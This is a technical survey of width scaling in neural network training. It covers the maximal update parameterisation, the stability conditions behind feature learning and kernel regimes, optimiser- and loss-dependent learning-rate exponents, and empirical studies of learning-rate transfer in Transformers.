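To compare all such choices, Yang and Hu write the weights of layer $\ell$ as $W^\ell = N^{-a_\ell}w^\ell$. The trainable weights $w^\ell$ start with variance $N^{-2b_\ell}$, and the learning rate is $\eta N^{-c}$. The exponents $a_\ell$, $b_\ell$ and $c$ define a parameterisation. With $L$ hidden layers, layer 1 is the input layer, layers 2 to $L$ are hidden-to-hidden, and layer $L+1$ is the output layer. The standard parameterisation (SP) here uses a learning rate of order $1/N$.

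| Parameterisation | $a$: input, hidden, output | $b$: input, hidden, output | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0, 0, 0 | 0, ½, ½ | 1 |
| Neural tangent | 0, ½, ½ | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Mean-field (one hidden layer) | 0, –, 1 | 0, –, 0 | −1 |
| Maximal update (muP) | −½, 0, ½ | ½, ½, ½ | 0 |

These exponents are partly redundant, because a multiplier is equivalent to smaller initial weights and a separate learning rate. Only two properties of each layer affect training. One is the variance of its effective weights $W^\ell$, which is $N^{-2(a_\ell+b_\ell)}$. The other is their effective learning rate $\eta N^{-c_\ell}$, with $c_\ell = c + 2a_\ell$. The multiplier counts twice in $c_\ell$ because it scales both the gradient and the effect of a change in $w^\ell$. In these terms, the table becomes much easier to read:

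| Parameterisation | Initial variance: input, hidden, output | Learning rate: input, hidden, output | Change in the features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | $1,\ 1/N,\ 1/N$ | $1/N,\ 1/N,\ 1/N$ | $N^{-1/2}$ |
| Neural tangent | $1,\ 1/N,\ 1/N$ | $1,\ 1/N,\ 1/N$ | $N^{-1/2}$ |
| Mean-field | $1,\ –,\ 1/N^2$ | $N,\ –,\ 1/N$ | $1$ |
| Maximal update | $1,\ 1/N,\ 1/N^2$ | $N,\ 1,\ 1/N$ | $1$ |

The input weights have variance of order one because their fan-in, the dimension of the data, does not grow with $N$. Any hidden-to-hidden weights have variance $1/N$. The parameterisations differ only in the output weights and the learning rates.

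### Conditions for a stable limit

Yang and Hu require the preactivations and activations to be of order one at the start, and neither they nor the output may grow with the width at any fixed training step. A network that violates this will eventually exceed the range of the low-precision numbers that engineers use for large models. At initialisation, the requirement amounts to

$$a_1 + b_1 = 0, \qquad a_\ell + b_\ell = \tfrac12 \ \ (2 \le \ell \le L), \qquad p = a_{L+1} + b_{L+1} \ge \tfrac12.$$

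The middle condition is the $1/N$ rule for hidden layers. For the output weights, whose size is $N^{-p}$, there is only an upper limit.

The conditions for training depend on how far the hidden preactivations move. A gradient that arrives at a hidden layer has the size of an output weight, because matrices of variance $1/N$ preserve its size on the way back. This size is $N^{-p}$ at first, but training changes the output weights by order $N^{-c_{L+1}}$, so the larger of the two counts. Multiplying by the layer's learning rate gives the size of each weight change. When the changed weights next act on an input, their $N$ contributions line up, which adds a factor of $N$. The input layer lacks this factor because it has a fixed number of inputs. The preactivations of layer $\ell$ therefore move by order $N^{-r_\ell}$, with

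$$r_\ell = \min(p, c_{L+1}) + c_\ell - 1 \ \ (2 \le \ell \le L), \qquad r_1 = \min(p, c_{L+1}) + c_1.$$

The smallest of these exponents, $r$, determines how far the last hidden layer's activations move. Training is stable if

$$r \ge 0, \qquad c_{L+1} \ge 1, \qquad p + r \ge 1.$$

The first condition keeps the features from growing with the width. The second limits the effect of changes in the output weights, which adds up to order $N^{1-c_{L+1}}$. The third limits the effect of changing features on the initial output weights, which adds up to order $N^{1-p-r}$. If neither of the last two conditions holds with equality, the output does not change in the limit, and Yang and Hu call the parameterisation trivial.

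The third condition explains why the output layer controls feature learning. The usual output variance of $1/N$ gives $p = 1/2$, so $r$ must be at least $1/2$, and no stable learning rates can move the features by more than order $N^{-1/2}$. Moving them by order one requires $r = 0$ and $p \geq 1$, which means an output variance of $1/N^2$ or less. Raising the learning rate of SP from $1/N$ to $1/\sqrt{N}$ also sets $r = 0$, but the output then changes by order $\sqrt{N}$ in one step.

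### Either features or a kernel

Yang and Hu proved that every stable, nontrivial parameterisation belongs to exactly one of two classes. If $r = 0$, the network learns features, and its feature kernel changes too. If $r > 0$, the network is in the kernel regime, and for squared error its output follows

$$f_{t+1}(x) = f_t(x) + \eta\,K(x,x_t)\,e_t,$$

where $x_t$ is the training input at step $t$, $e_t$ is the error on it and $K$ is a fixed kernel. The result is not true by definition. The kernel regime concerns the output and feature learning concerns the hidden activations, so a network could conceivably have both or neither.

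The proof covers fully connected networks trained by stochastic gradient descent for a fixed number of steps, with either the hyperbolic tangent or a close, smooth approximation to the rectifier as the nonlinearity. Yang and Hu expect the theorem to hold for generic nonlinearities, but linear networks are an exception. In a linear network with one hidden layer where only the input weights are trained, the activations change by order one, but the output is linear in those weights and so follows a fixed kernel exactly. A bounded nonlinearity prevents this because, in the kernel regime, doubling the learning rate doubles the change in the output, which cannot continue once the changes are large enough to saturate the neurons.

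The theorem excludes some plausible theories of training. For example, no parameterisation in this family has as its infinite-width limit the kernel equation corrected by a term proportional to the square of the error. As in networks with one hidden layer, the predictions of a feature-learning limit do not depend on which initial weights were drawn.

Yang and Hu proved that, in the kernel regime, pretraining does not help when the new task requires a new output layer. Even if one later fine-tunes every layer, the result is the same as starting from a random network. If the old output layer stays in use, pretraining can still help through that layer's weights.

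### From the standard to the maximal update parameterisation

Since $r$ is the smallest of the exponents $r_\ell$, a network can have $r = 0$ while some of its layers hardly learn. Yang and Hu's first modification of SP divides the output by $\sqrt{N}$ and uses a learning rate of order one. The hidden-to-hidden matrices then change the features by order one. But the input layer has $r_1 = 1$, so its updates move the first preactivations by only $1/N$, or 0.0001 at a width of 10,000, and in the limit the input weights stay at their random initial values.

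Their second modification raises the input layer's effective learning rate by a factor of $N$ without changing its initial weights. All the exponents $r_\ell$ are then zero, and the resulting parameterisation is muP. They proved that muP is the only stable parameterisation in the family in which every layer's update has an effect of order one and the initial output weights also contribute to learning. With a single hidden layer, muP is the same as the mean-field parameterisation.

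One can also get muP from the neural tangent parameterisation by reducing the variance of the output weights from $1/N$ to $1/N^2$ and multiplying the learning rates of all earlier layers by $N$. There is a continuous path between the two. *Tensor Programs IVb* (Yang and Littwin, 2023) points out that for every $s$ between 0 and ½ there is a stable parameterisation in which all hidden layers move by order $N^{-s}$ and the output weights are of order $N^{s-1}$. Only $s = 0$, which is muP, leads to feature learning in the limit.

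### Small updates with a large effect

In muP, one training step changes each hidden-to-hidden weight by order $1/N$, while the initial weights are of order $1/\sqrt{N}$. The updates and the initial weights still have comparable effects on the next layer. The contributions of the initial weights have random signs, so they partly cancel and their sum is of order one. The contributions of the updates mostly have the same sign, because gradient descent computes the updates from the activations they later multiply, so their sum is of order $N \times 1/N = 1$.

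The table shows the orders of magnitude for a width of 10,000, with all constants set to one.

| Matrix | Typical entry | Frobenius norm | Largest singular value | Effect on a preactivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 0.01 | 100 | 2 | 1 |
| One muP update | 0.0001 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Independent random entries of the same size | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| One neural tangent update | 0.000001 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

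A muP update matters as much as the initial weights because its spectral norm (largest singular value) is comparable to theirs, even though its entries and Frobenius norm are much smaller. The same is true of low-rank additions to a random matrix. The spectral norm is the relevant measure because an update from one example has rank one, and the incoming signal points largely along its one direction. A muP update can also push an isolated eigenvalue out of the random part of the spectrum, which a neural tangent update cannot do in the limit.

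This leads to a condition that covers all layers at once. A signal with entries of order one has length $\sqrt{\text{fan-in}}$ when it enters a layer and should have length $\sqrt{\text{fan-out}}$ when it leaves. Both the initial matrix and its updates should therefore satisfy

$$\|W^\ell\| \sim \sqrt{\frac{\text{fan-out}}{\text{fan-in}}}, \qquad \|\Delta W^\ell\| \sim \sqrt{\frac{\text{fan-out}}{\text{fan-in}}},$$

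where the double bars denote the spectral norm. Yang, Simon and Bernstein proposed this condition in 2023. For a hidden-to-hidden matrix, the norm should be of order one, which gives a variance of $1/N$. For a single output neuron it should be $1/\sqrt{N}$, which gives weights of order $1/N$ and a variance of $1/N^2$. Output weights of variance $1/N$ have norm one, too large by a factor of $\sqrt{N}$. That does no harm at the start, when their signs are unrelated to the activations, but after an update the two align and the excess appears in the output.

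### Hidden weights of variance 1/N²

Output weights of variance $1/N^2$ make feature learning possible, and several mathematical treatments of deep mean-field limits give the same variance to all weights after the input layer. *Training Integrable Parameterizations of Deep Neural Networks in the Infinite-Width Limit* (Hajjar, Chizat and Giraud, 2021) analyzes these networks when they have four or more layers of weights, initialized independently with zero mean. It proves that if the learning rates stay constant during training, the output either never changes in the limit or explodes.

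In the infinite-width limit, a network with four weight matrices and a nonlinearity that is zero at zero starts at a stationary point, where all suitably scaled gradients are zero. The first hidden layer has activations of order one, but each hidden matrix after it shrinks the signal by a factor of $\sqrt{N}$, and gradients shrink by the same factor on the way back. The gradient for a weight is the product of a forward signal and a backward one. For each of the four matrices, at least one of these signals has passed through a random hidden matrix and vanishes in the limit. With only three weight matrices, the middle one can learn because neither signal has shrunk before reaching it. This agrees with earlier proofs that such networks can reach a global minimum from an ordinary random start if they have two or three layers.

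Hajjar and colleagues found that the network can start learning if the learning rates for the first step are very large, growing as a power of $N$. That step amplifies the small random signals into weight changes aligned with the data, and training can then continue with ordinary rates. They proved that the result is equivalent to muP with the initial hidden-to-hidden weights subtracted after the first step. The random part of the hidden matrices, which has variance $1/N^2$, has no effect in the limit, so only what the network has learned remains.

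Two other remedies worked less well. If the biases do not shrink with the width, the network leaves the stationary point, but its updates depend only weakly on the input. If the weights have a nonzero mean, all entries of a hidden matrix receive the same update in the limit, so the neurons in a layer cannot specialise. Both effects harmed learning in image classification experiments, which also showed large differences between nonlinearities that the theory does not explain.

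### Mean-field equations for a network that learns

The theory of recurrent networks replaces N neurons with one typical neuron, and the same can be done for a deep network during training. Yang and Hu derive the limit with a method called Tensor Programs, in which they represent the entire training run as a sequence of matrix multiplications, functions applied to each neuron and averages over neurons. At every step, the neurons in a layer behave like independent samples from one distribution, and Yang and Hu calculate how each operation changes that distribution.

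For a network with two hidden layers in muP, let $x_t$ now be the activation of a typical first-layer neuron at training step $t$. Let $\delta_t$ be $N$ times the derivative of the output with respect to the preactivation of a typical second-layer neuron. With one training example per step, that second-layer preactivation is

$$h_t = G_t + \sum_{s<t} R_{ts}\,\delta_s + \eta\sum_{s<t} e_s\,C_{ts}\,\delta_s, \qquad C_{ts} = \langle x_t x_s\rangle.$$

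The first term, $G_t$, is Gaussian noise with covariance $\langle G_tG_s\rangle = C_{ts}$, and comes from the initial random weights. The last term comes from the learned changes in the weights. It is a sum of multiples of $\delta_s$ over earlier steps $s$, with larger multiples for steps where the error was large and the first-layer activations resembled those at step $t$.

The middle term exists because backpropagation uses the same matrix $W$ as the forward pass. A gradient step changes the first layer's activations partly in proportion to $W^{T}\delta$, where $\delta$ is the vector of gradients in the second layer. The next forward pass multiplies this by $W$, and entry $i$ of the product is

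$$(WW^{T}\delta)_i = \delta_i\sum_j W_{ij}^2 + \sum_{k\neq i}\delta_k\sum_j W_{ij}W_{kj}.$$

The first sum has $N$ positive terms of about $1/N$ each, so it returns a full copy of $\delta_i$. The second behaves like Gaussian noise in the limit. The copy would vanish if the backward pass used an independent matrix instead of $W^{T}$. The copy corresponds to the feedback in a recurrent network with correlated couplings, and $R_{ts}$ is again a response function, which measures how strongly first-layer activations at step $t$ depend on the noise in the gradient signal they received at step $s$.

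Bordelon and Pehlevan used the path integral of dynamical mean-field theory to derive equations of this kind in 2022. Averaging over initial weights of variance $1/N$ again gives an exponent proportional to $N$, so a saddle point dominates the integral. The order parameters include the average products of activations and of gradients in each layer, for every pair of inputs and training times. The response functions are the remaining order parameters. The average products keep their initial values in the kernel limit but change during training in the feature-learning limit, where one solves for them iteratively, as in the recurrent case.

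The equations are exact in the limit, but solving them takes a lot of computation. Every step depends on all earlier ones, so Yang and Hu estimate that the time and memory for $t$ steps grow at least as $t^2$. The averages rarely have closed forms, and even for polynomial nonlinearities the computation needed to evaluate them exactly grows exponentially with the number of steps. Yang and Hu therefore checked the theory over only a few steps, with linear and quadratic neurons. Networks of width 1,024 and 4,096 matched the theory, although those with quadratic neurons approached the limit more slowly.

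### Word analogies and handwritten characters

For realistic tasks, Yang and Hu used linear networks with one hidden layer. In muP, an infinitely wide network of this type with $d$ inputs and $d_o$ outputs is equivalent to one with $d + d_o$ hidden neurons and a particular non-random initialization, so they could train the infinite-width limit directly.

In the first task, Word2Vec, the network learns to predict a word from the words around it. After training, its hidden layer gives each word a vector. The test is to complete analogies, such as finding the word that relates to "queen" as "man" relates to "woman". Yang and Hu trained on two Wikipedia extracts, text8 and the larger fil9.

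| Network | Accuracy, text8 | Accuracy, fil9 |
|---|---|---|
| Width 256 | 41.58% | 54.24% |
| Width 1,024 | 42.56% | 55.69% |
| muP limit | 43.31% | 56.45% |
| Kernel limit | 0% | 0% |

The kernel limit's score of zero follows from the theory, because its word vectors stay random and it therefore picks an answer at random from more than 70,000 words. The scores of finite networks approach the muP limit's score from below as the networks become wider, which is the more informative result.

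The second task used Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. The network sees one example of each of five characters and must then classify new examples, so guessing would give 20% accuracy. It first trains on many such problems to find weights that adapt quickly. The muP limit of a linear network reached 66.42%, and finite networks came close, with 64.54% for 8 neurons and 66.21% for 32. The neural tangent kernel, which keeps features fixed, reached 47.82% for a rectifier network and 41.68% for a linear one, so on this task learning features raised accuracy more than adding a nonlinearity did.

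Yang and Hu tuned the initial variances at each finite width, so their finite-width results also represent networks in SP. The poor scores therefore come from the kernel limit, and ordinary networks of moderate width learn features. A later paper, *Efficient Computation of Deep Nonlinear Infinite-Width Neural Networks that Learn Features*, avoids the computational problem for deep nonlinear networks by taking the limit of a modified, projected form of gradient descent. This limit outperformed normally trained finite networks on CIFAR-10 and Omniglot.

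### Different exponents for Adam

Most large networks learn with Adam, an optimiser that divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the typical size of its recent gradients. Each weight therefore moves by about the learning rate at every step, however small its gradient. In the first step, Adam essentially uses only the gradient's sign. With Adam, the size of the output weights no longer affects how far the hidden weights move, so the learning rates need different powers of $N$.

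Yang and Littwin worked out these powers for Adam and similar optimisers. The initial variances stay the same, and the learning rates for the effective weights become:

| Parameterisation and optimiser | Input | Hidden | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| muP, gradient descent | $N$ | $1$ | $1/N$ |
| muP, Adam | $1$ | $1/N$ | $1/N$ |
| Neural tangent, gradient descent | $1$ | $1/N$ | $1/N$ |
| Neural tangent, Adam | $N^{-1/2}$ | $N^{-3/2}$ | $1/N$ |

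The Adam learning rates for muP follow from the size of the updates. A hidden neuron sums $N$ aligned changes, so each must be of order $1/N$. A first-layer neuron has a fixed number of inputs, so its weights can change by order one.

Adam also needs a fourth exponent because its denominator contains a small constant that prevents division by zero. When the output layer's factor of $1/N$ in muP is written as a multiplier, the gradients of all layers shrink as $1/N$. In a wide enough network, they would fall below a fixed constant, and Adam would stop normalising them. Multiplying the gradients by $N$ or shrinking the constant as $1/N$ prevents this.

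With these changes, a stable and nontrivial limit again either learns features or has fixed ones. Yang and Littwin proved this for smooth, rectifier-like nonlinearities and optimisers whose first update has the sign of the gradient. When the features are fixed, pretraining is still useless, but a nonlinear operator replaces the kernel. The change in the output is still proportional to the learning rate but no longer to the errors.

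Yang and Littwin also remark that SP learns features with Adam, because its largest stable learning rate is of order $1/N$. At that rate the hidden activations do change by order one, but the output violates their own stability condition $p + r \ge 1$, since $p = 1/2$ and $r = 0$. In the first step, Adam moves each hidden neuron in the direction that reduces the error. The $N$ contributions to the change in output, each of order $N^{-1/2}$, therefore have the same sign and add up to order $\sqrt{N}$, or about 100 at a width of 10,000. Output weights of variance $1/N^2$ reduce this change to order one.

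## Learning rates across widths: prediction and measurement

In the standard parameterisation (SP), all layers share one learning rate, written $\eta N^{-c}$. For gradient descent, the stability conditions predict that as the width grows, the output grows without bound if $c < 1$ and the hidden features stop changing if $c \geq 1$. Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2026) add in *A Gaussian Process View on Observation Noise and Initialization* that with one shared rate, the first layer and the biases do not learn in the infinite-width limit.

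Most large networks nevertheless use SP, and engineers retune the learning rate at each size. These networks train stably and learn useful features. In *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling*, Haas, Bordt and colleagues (2025) found that the best learning rates for such networks fall much more slowly than $1/N$, often roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$. From width 256 to width 4,096, a $1/\sqrt{N}$ rule reduces the learning rate 4-fold, compared with the 16-fold reduction the theory requires.

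### Early transients and weak alignment

Real networks may be too narrow for the limit to apply, but the "catapult" effect, which occurs at finite width, cannot stabilize training in SP unless the learning rate shrinks as $1/N$. Lewkowycz and colleagues described the effect in 2020. It depends on the sharpness $\lambda$, the largest curvature of the loss in any direction. In their model, a linear network with one hidden layer and squared error, the loss falls steadily if the learning rate is below $2/\lambda$, and training diverges above $4/\lambda$. Between these values the loss rises at first, but the sharpness falls until training becomes stable. Haas and colleagues repeated the analysis for SP and found that the sharpness grows in the first steps unless the learning rate shrinks as $1/N$.

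Another candidate is the alignment between weight updates and activations. Training changes a layer's preactivations in two ways:

$$\Delta h = \Delta W\,x + W_0\,\Delta x,$$

where $W_0$ is the initial weight matrix and $\Delta W$ and $\Delta x$ are the changes since the start. The theory assumes that the $N$ contributions to $\Delta W\,x$ line up. If they had random signs instead, learning rates of order $1/\sqrt{N}$ would be stable. In 2024 Everett and colleagues suggested that alignment weakens in this way in practice, which would account for the whole gap.

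They had measured only the alignment of the current weights with the current activations, which mixes the two terms. Haas and colleagues measured each term separately with the score

$$\frac{|Ax|}{\|A\|\,|x|},$$

where $\|A\|$ is the largest singular value of the matrix $A$. The score is one if $x$ points in the direction that $A$ stretches most. They trained Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, at several widths. The scores tended to fall during training, but even after about 2,000 batches they hardly depended on the width. If the missing alignment explained the learning rates, the scores would have fallen roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$.

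### What cross-entropy changes

Haas and colleagues concluded that the loss function explains the puzzle. With squared error, the derivative of the loss with respect to an output is $f - y$, the output minus the target. An output of 100 produces an error signal of about 100, which makes the next update even larger.

Classifiers and language models usually train with cross-entropy instead. The network has one output $f_i$ per class, and the softmax function turns the outputs into probabilities:

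$$p_i = \frac{e^{f_i}}{\sum_j e^{f_j}}.$$

The loss is minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability. Its derivative with respect to $f_i$ is $p_i - y_i$, where $y_i$ is one for the correct class and zero for the others. This derivative lies between $-1$ and $1$, however large the outputs become.

Haas and colleagues proved that the exponent $c$ has three ranges for networks with at least two hidden layers trained for a fixed number of gradient descent steps. The second and third columns describe training with cross-entropy.

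| Exponent | Outputs | Change in hidden features | Cross-entropy | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $c \ge 1$ | bounded | $N^{-1/2}$ or less | stable | stable |
| $\tfrac12 \le c < 1$ | grow as $N^{1-c}$ | $N^{1/2-c}$ | stable | diverges |
| $c < \tfrac12$ | diverge | diverges | diverges | diverges |

In the middle range, called controlled divergence, the outputs grow with the width, but the loss, the gradients and the activations stay bounded. At $c = 1/2$, the updates to the hidden-to-hidden matrices change the features by order one at any width, so networks in SP learn features in the infinite-width limit, although the first layer's activations change only by order $1/N$.

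The drawback is that the outputs grow as $\sqrt{N}$. At a width of 10,000 they are of order 100, so the softmax assigns almost all the probability to one class, and the network memorises a training example in a single step. Haas and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why networks in SP are often overconfident.

Haas and colleagues found that applying squared error to the softmax probabilities did not allow the learning rate to fall more slowly as width grows, so bounded probabilities alone are not enough. The gradient of this loss includes the slope of the softmax, which vanishes when the outputs are large.

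With plain gradient descent, the largest stable learning rate should fall with width $N$ as $1/N$ for squared error and as $1/\sqrt{N}$ for cross-entropy. With cross-entropy and only one hidden layer, it should not fall, because there are no hidden-to-hidden matrices to become unstable. In layered networks with widths of up to 16,384, the measured thresholds agreed well with all three predicted exponents, and the best learning rates were often close to the thresholds. Language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters also followed the $1/\sqrt{N}$ rule under gradient descent.

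The theory also predicts that cross-entropy has a larger advantage over squared error in SP than in the maximal update parameterisation (muP), where the outputs do not diverge under either loss. Eight-layer networks showed this pattern on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

Most language models are trained with Adam, however, and for them cross-entropy is only part of the explanation. Adam limits the size of each update, and in deep layered networks its best learning rate fell about as fast as $1/N$. In Transformers it fell roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$, but the decline became closer to $1/N$ when Haas and colleagues removed the trainable scale factors from the normalisation layers. These layers bring activations to a standard size and then multiply each one by its own trainable factor. Changing a factor affects one activation directly, without a sum over $N$ inputs, so the factors can be trained at larger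 learning rates than the hidden matrices, and benefit from them. The evidence for this second cause is experimental, since the theorem covers only gradient descent.

### Tuning a narrow network to train a wide one

If networks of all large widths train in nearly the same way, they should also have nearly the same best learning rate. Engineers could then find that rate on a narrow network, which takes less compute to train, and use it for a wide one. Researchers call this learning-rate transfer, and it is the practical benefit they hope to get from muP.

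Yang and colleagues provided the original evidence in 2021, when they tested transfer in Transformers with up to 6.7 billion parameters. In 2024 Lingle studied transfer in models with up to 10 billion. Both figures come from *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2026). Many developers of openly documented language models have since adopted variants of muP.

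A proof came later, for a simple case. Hayou (2026), in *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP*, defines transfer as the convergence of the best learning rate to a positive constant as $N$ grows. He considers a deep linear network with squared error and trains only its $L$ hidden-to-hidden matrices, using gradient descent on all $P$ training examples at once. After one step, the output is a polynomial in the learning rate:

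$$f_1(x) = f_0(x) + \phi_1\eta + \phi_2\eta^2 + \cdots + \phi_L\eta^L.$$

In muP, the initial output $f_0$ vanishes as $N$ grows, and each coefficient $\phi_k$ is at most of order $N^{-(k-1)/2}$. Only $\phi_1$ survives. In the limit, the outputs on the training set are therefore proportional to $\eta$, and the loss is a parabola with its minimum at

$$\eta_\infty = \frac{P}{L}\,\frac{y^{T}Ky}{|Ky|^2}.$$

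Here $y$ is the vector of targets and $K$ contains the inner products of the inputs, divided by the input dimension. With a single example whose input entries have mean square one, the best rate is $1/L$. The best rate at finite width differs from the limit by order $N^{-1/2}$, so halving the difference takes about four times the width. In SP, the best rate tends to zero as the width grows.

Hayou also proved convergence for any fixed number of steps. The proof does not cover nonlinear networks, Adam or cross-entropy, so it shows that transfer can follow from the limit, but not that it does in language models.

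### Which rules a Transformer needs

Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, asked which parts of muP matter in practice. They trained language models with AdamW, which is Adam with weight decay, a steady shrinking of the weights. If the shared learning rate in SP is of order $1/N$, the two parameterisations differ in four ways:

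| Setting | SP | muP |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate of the embedding | $1/N$ | $1$ |
| Variance of the output weights | $1/N$ | $1/N^2$ |
| Learning rate of the normalisation factors | $1/N$ | $1$ |
| Divisor of the attention scores | $\sqrt{d}$ | $d$ |

The embedding is a table with one vector for each token (a word or part of a word). The attention scores are inner products of vectors with $d$ entries and determine how much the output at each token depends on the other tokens.

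Kalra and Barkeshli tested all 16 combinations at widths from 128 to 2,048. The best learning rate settled to a constant in both SP and muP. But training in SP was often unstable near that rate, so a simple formula for the loss fit about three times worse there. Changing only the embedding's learning rate in SP removed the instability and made transfer as good as in muP. Making the reverse change in muP made training unstable.

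The embedding is the input layer of a language model, so in theory a learning rate of $1/N$ leaves it almost untrained in wide networks. It is less clear why slow learning in one layer should make the whole network unstable.

Changing the attention divisor from $\sqrt{d}$ to $d$ only divided the scores by another factor of eight, since $d$ was 64 at every width. Yet making this change in SP, or undoing it in muP, made the loss more sensitive to learning rate errors as the width grew. Each configuration ran only once, so some of these differences may be noise.

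The output variance hardly mattered, although under Adam the outputs of SP should grow as $\sqrt{N}$. Kalra and Barkeshli suggest that warmup, a gradual increase of the learning rate at the start of training, compensates for the larger output weights.

Another reason is the size of the vocabulary. A language model has one output per token in its vocabulary, and the number of outputs is often much larger than the width. A random output matrix with 1,000 inputs and 100,000 outputs has singular values between about $9g$ and $11g$, so it stretches every change in the features by nearly the same factor. Even a change aligned with the weights cannot make the outputs much larger, on average over the vocabulary, than a random change of the same size would. The predicted growth as $\sqrt{N}$ assumes that the number of outputs is fixed and much smaller than the width.

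This fits measurements in *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (Shigida, Hanin and Gromov, 2026), which used models with about 100,000 outputs. In these models, the initial output weights responded to feature changes as if the two were unrelated. The same geometry makes Haas and colleagues' alignment score less informative for a language model's output layer, where even an unrelated signal scores about 0.9.

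Image classifiers with ten classes have no such protection. Haas and colleagues trained them with muP's learning rates but SP's output variance, a combination that Everett and colleagues had recommended for Transformers. The best learning rate fell as the width grew, so it did not transfer across widths.

Vocabulary size may also change the right learning rate for the embedding. The theory behind muP keeps the vocabulary fixed while the width grows. Hayou and Liu (2025), in *Optimal Embedding Learning Rate in LLMs*, let both grow in a simplified linear model. They found that the embedding's learning rate should exceed that of the hidden layers by a factor of about $\sqrt{N}$, whereas muP prescribes a factor of $N$. If the hidden layers' rate is of order $1/N$, the embedding's rate should then fall as $1/\sqrt{N}$. They observed roughly this decline in Transformers with a vocabulary of 32,768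 tokens and widths from 256 to 4,096. Kalra and Barkeshli compared only a constant rate with one of order $1/N$, so their results do not rule out an exponent between $0$ and $-1$.

### Weight decay and long training runs

AdamW multiplies each weight by $1 - \eta\lambda$ at every step, where $\lambda$ now stands for the weight decay strength. When muP divides a wider network's learning rate $\eta$ by $m$, one can either leave $\lambda$ unchanged or use independent weight decay, which multiplies $\lambda$ by $m$ to keep $\eta\lambda$ constant. In *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025) trained language models on 20 billion tokens and found that learning rates transferred well only with independent weight decay.

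The reason lies in the size of an update relative to the weights. After enough training, the growth caused by updates balances the shrinking caused by weight decay, and the relative size settles at a value that depends only on the product:

$$\frac{\|\Delta W\|_F}{\|W\|_F} \propto \sqrt{\eta\lambda}.$$

The subscript denotes the Frobenius norm, and $\Delta W$ is now the update in a single step. In a network 16 times wider, muP makes the relative updates a quarter as large. With independent weight decay, the updates start at a quarter but gradually rise to the same relative size as in the narrow network. Good transfer in these experiments therefore required departing from muP's rule late in training.

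Kosson and colleagues attribute this to large batches. When a layer updates on a batch of $B$ examples, the change in its output for one example comes partly from that example and partly from the other $B - 1$. If the examples are unrelated, each of the others contributes about $1/\sqrt{N}$ as much as the example itself, and together they contribute about $\sqrt{B/N}$ times as much. This interference from other examples vanishes in the infinite-width limit because $B$ stays fixed. The experiments used batches of about a million tokens, so at a width of 2,048 the interference would be about 23 times the example's own contribution.

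At the start of training, real gradients are correlated, and muP's assumptions held briefly. The ratio of the updates' alignment to the weights' alignment then fell to about one at every width. After that, equal relative updates produce equal relative changes in the features.

These findings and those of Haas and colleagues, who found alignment nearly independent of width, can both hold because the two groups measured different things. Kosson and colleagues divide by the Frobenius norm of the update, which includes all its directions, while Haas and colleagues divide by its largest singular value. As an update spreads over more directions, its Frobenius norm grows relative to its largest singular value, so the alignment score based on the Frobenius norm can fall while the other does not. Haas and colleagues therefore consider the Frobenius version misleading. However, it is arguably more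 relevant for choosing Adam's learning rate, because Adam fixes the typical size of the update's entries and thus its Frobenius norm.

If muP's smaller updates are useful only early on, a longer warmup should be able to replace them. Kosson and colleagues tested this by dropping muP's scaling and multiplying the learning rate by a factor that rose exponentially from $1/m$ to one. Learning rates transferred well, although training was slightly less stable at high rates. A linear warmup over half the training run worked less well. ResNet image networks needed no extra warmup.

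Learning rates can transfer across widths without weight decay in some settings. Kalra and Barkeshli obtained reliable transfer without it over 10,000 steps in their most stable configurations. Shigida and colleagues studied normalised Transformers, which rescale their weight vectors to length one at every step and need no weight decay. The original version of this architecture did not transfer learning rates across widths. With muP's rules, the best base learning rate drifted slightly as width grew. It stayed almost constant when the learning rate for the hidden matrices was scaled as $N^{-3/4}$, in models of 0.26 to 3.2 billion parameters.

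The exponent $3/4$ is a compromise between $1$, the exponent for full alignment, and $1/2$, the exponent for no alignment. In a representative run, the measured exponents were briefly high at the start and later settled at 0.5 to 0.6. Shigida and colleagues found an average close to $3/4$ when they gave more weight to the steps in which the loss fell most, but they acknowledge that this weighting is not obviously the right one.

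### Larger models and other architectures

*How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (Zhou, Xing and colleagues, 2026) compares muP with a fitted formula for the learning rate in mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only part of the network. The formula, fitted to models with 0.55 to 3 billion parameters, gives a single learning rate proportional to N<sup>−0.22</sup>D<sup>−0.35</sup>, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. In models of both 4 and 12 billion parameters, trained on 500 billion tokens, the fitted rate gave clearly better results than muP transfer from a 2-billion-parameter model. After a final phase with a falling learning rate, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 43.5% on the MMLU knowledge test with the fitted rate and 42.2% with muP.

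This comparison does not isolate the width rule, because the muP recipe also included a rule for extending learning rates from about 200 billion tokens to 500 billion, and the 12-billion-parameter model required further rules for depth. Tuning separate learning rates for the embedding, the hidden layers and the output brought no noticeable gain over the single rate, which is hard to reconcile with Kalra and Barkeshli's result for the embedding.

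Differences in architecture may explain some of the disagreement. The internal signals in Zhou and colleagues' SP models did not grow with width, whereas muP's originators had reported that they did. Zhou and colleagues' models normalise the vectors that form the attention scores, and when the scores were computed without this step, they grew with width. Modern normalisation seems to remove some of the problems that muP was meant to solve.

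Seo and colleagues tested networks that combine Transformer layers with state-space layers, which process a sequence by updating a running state. The theory behind muP does not cover state-space layers, and other researchers had derived special rules for them. Under the original muP rules, the best learning rate still stayed the same across widths of 256, 512 and 1,024 in each of the seven architectures tested. Under the special rules, it shifted with width in all six architectures that contained state-space layers. Neighbouring learning rates in the search differed by a factor of about three, so a small shift could have gone unnoticed.

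The hybrids even failed the usual test for a correct muP implementation, which checks that activations are the same size at every width after a few steps. Seo and colleagues credit Adam, which equalises the updates of components with very different gradients. The special rules assume a running state that grows with the network, but in practice its size stays at 16.

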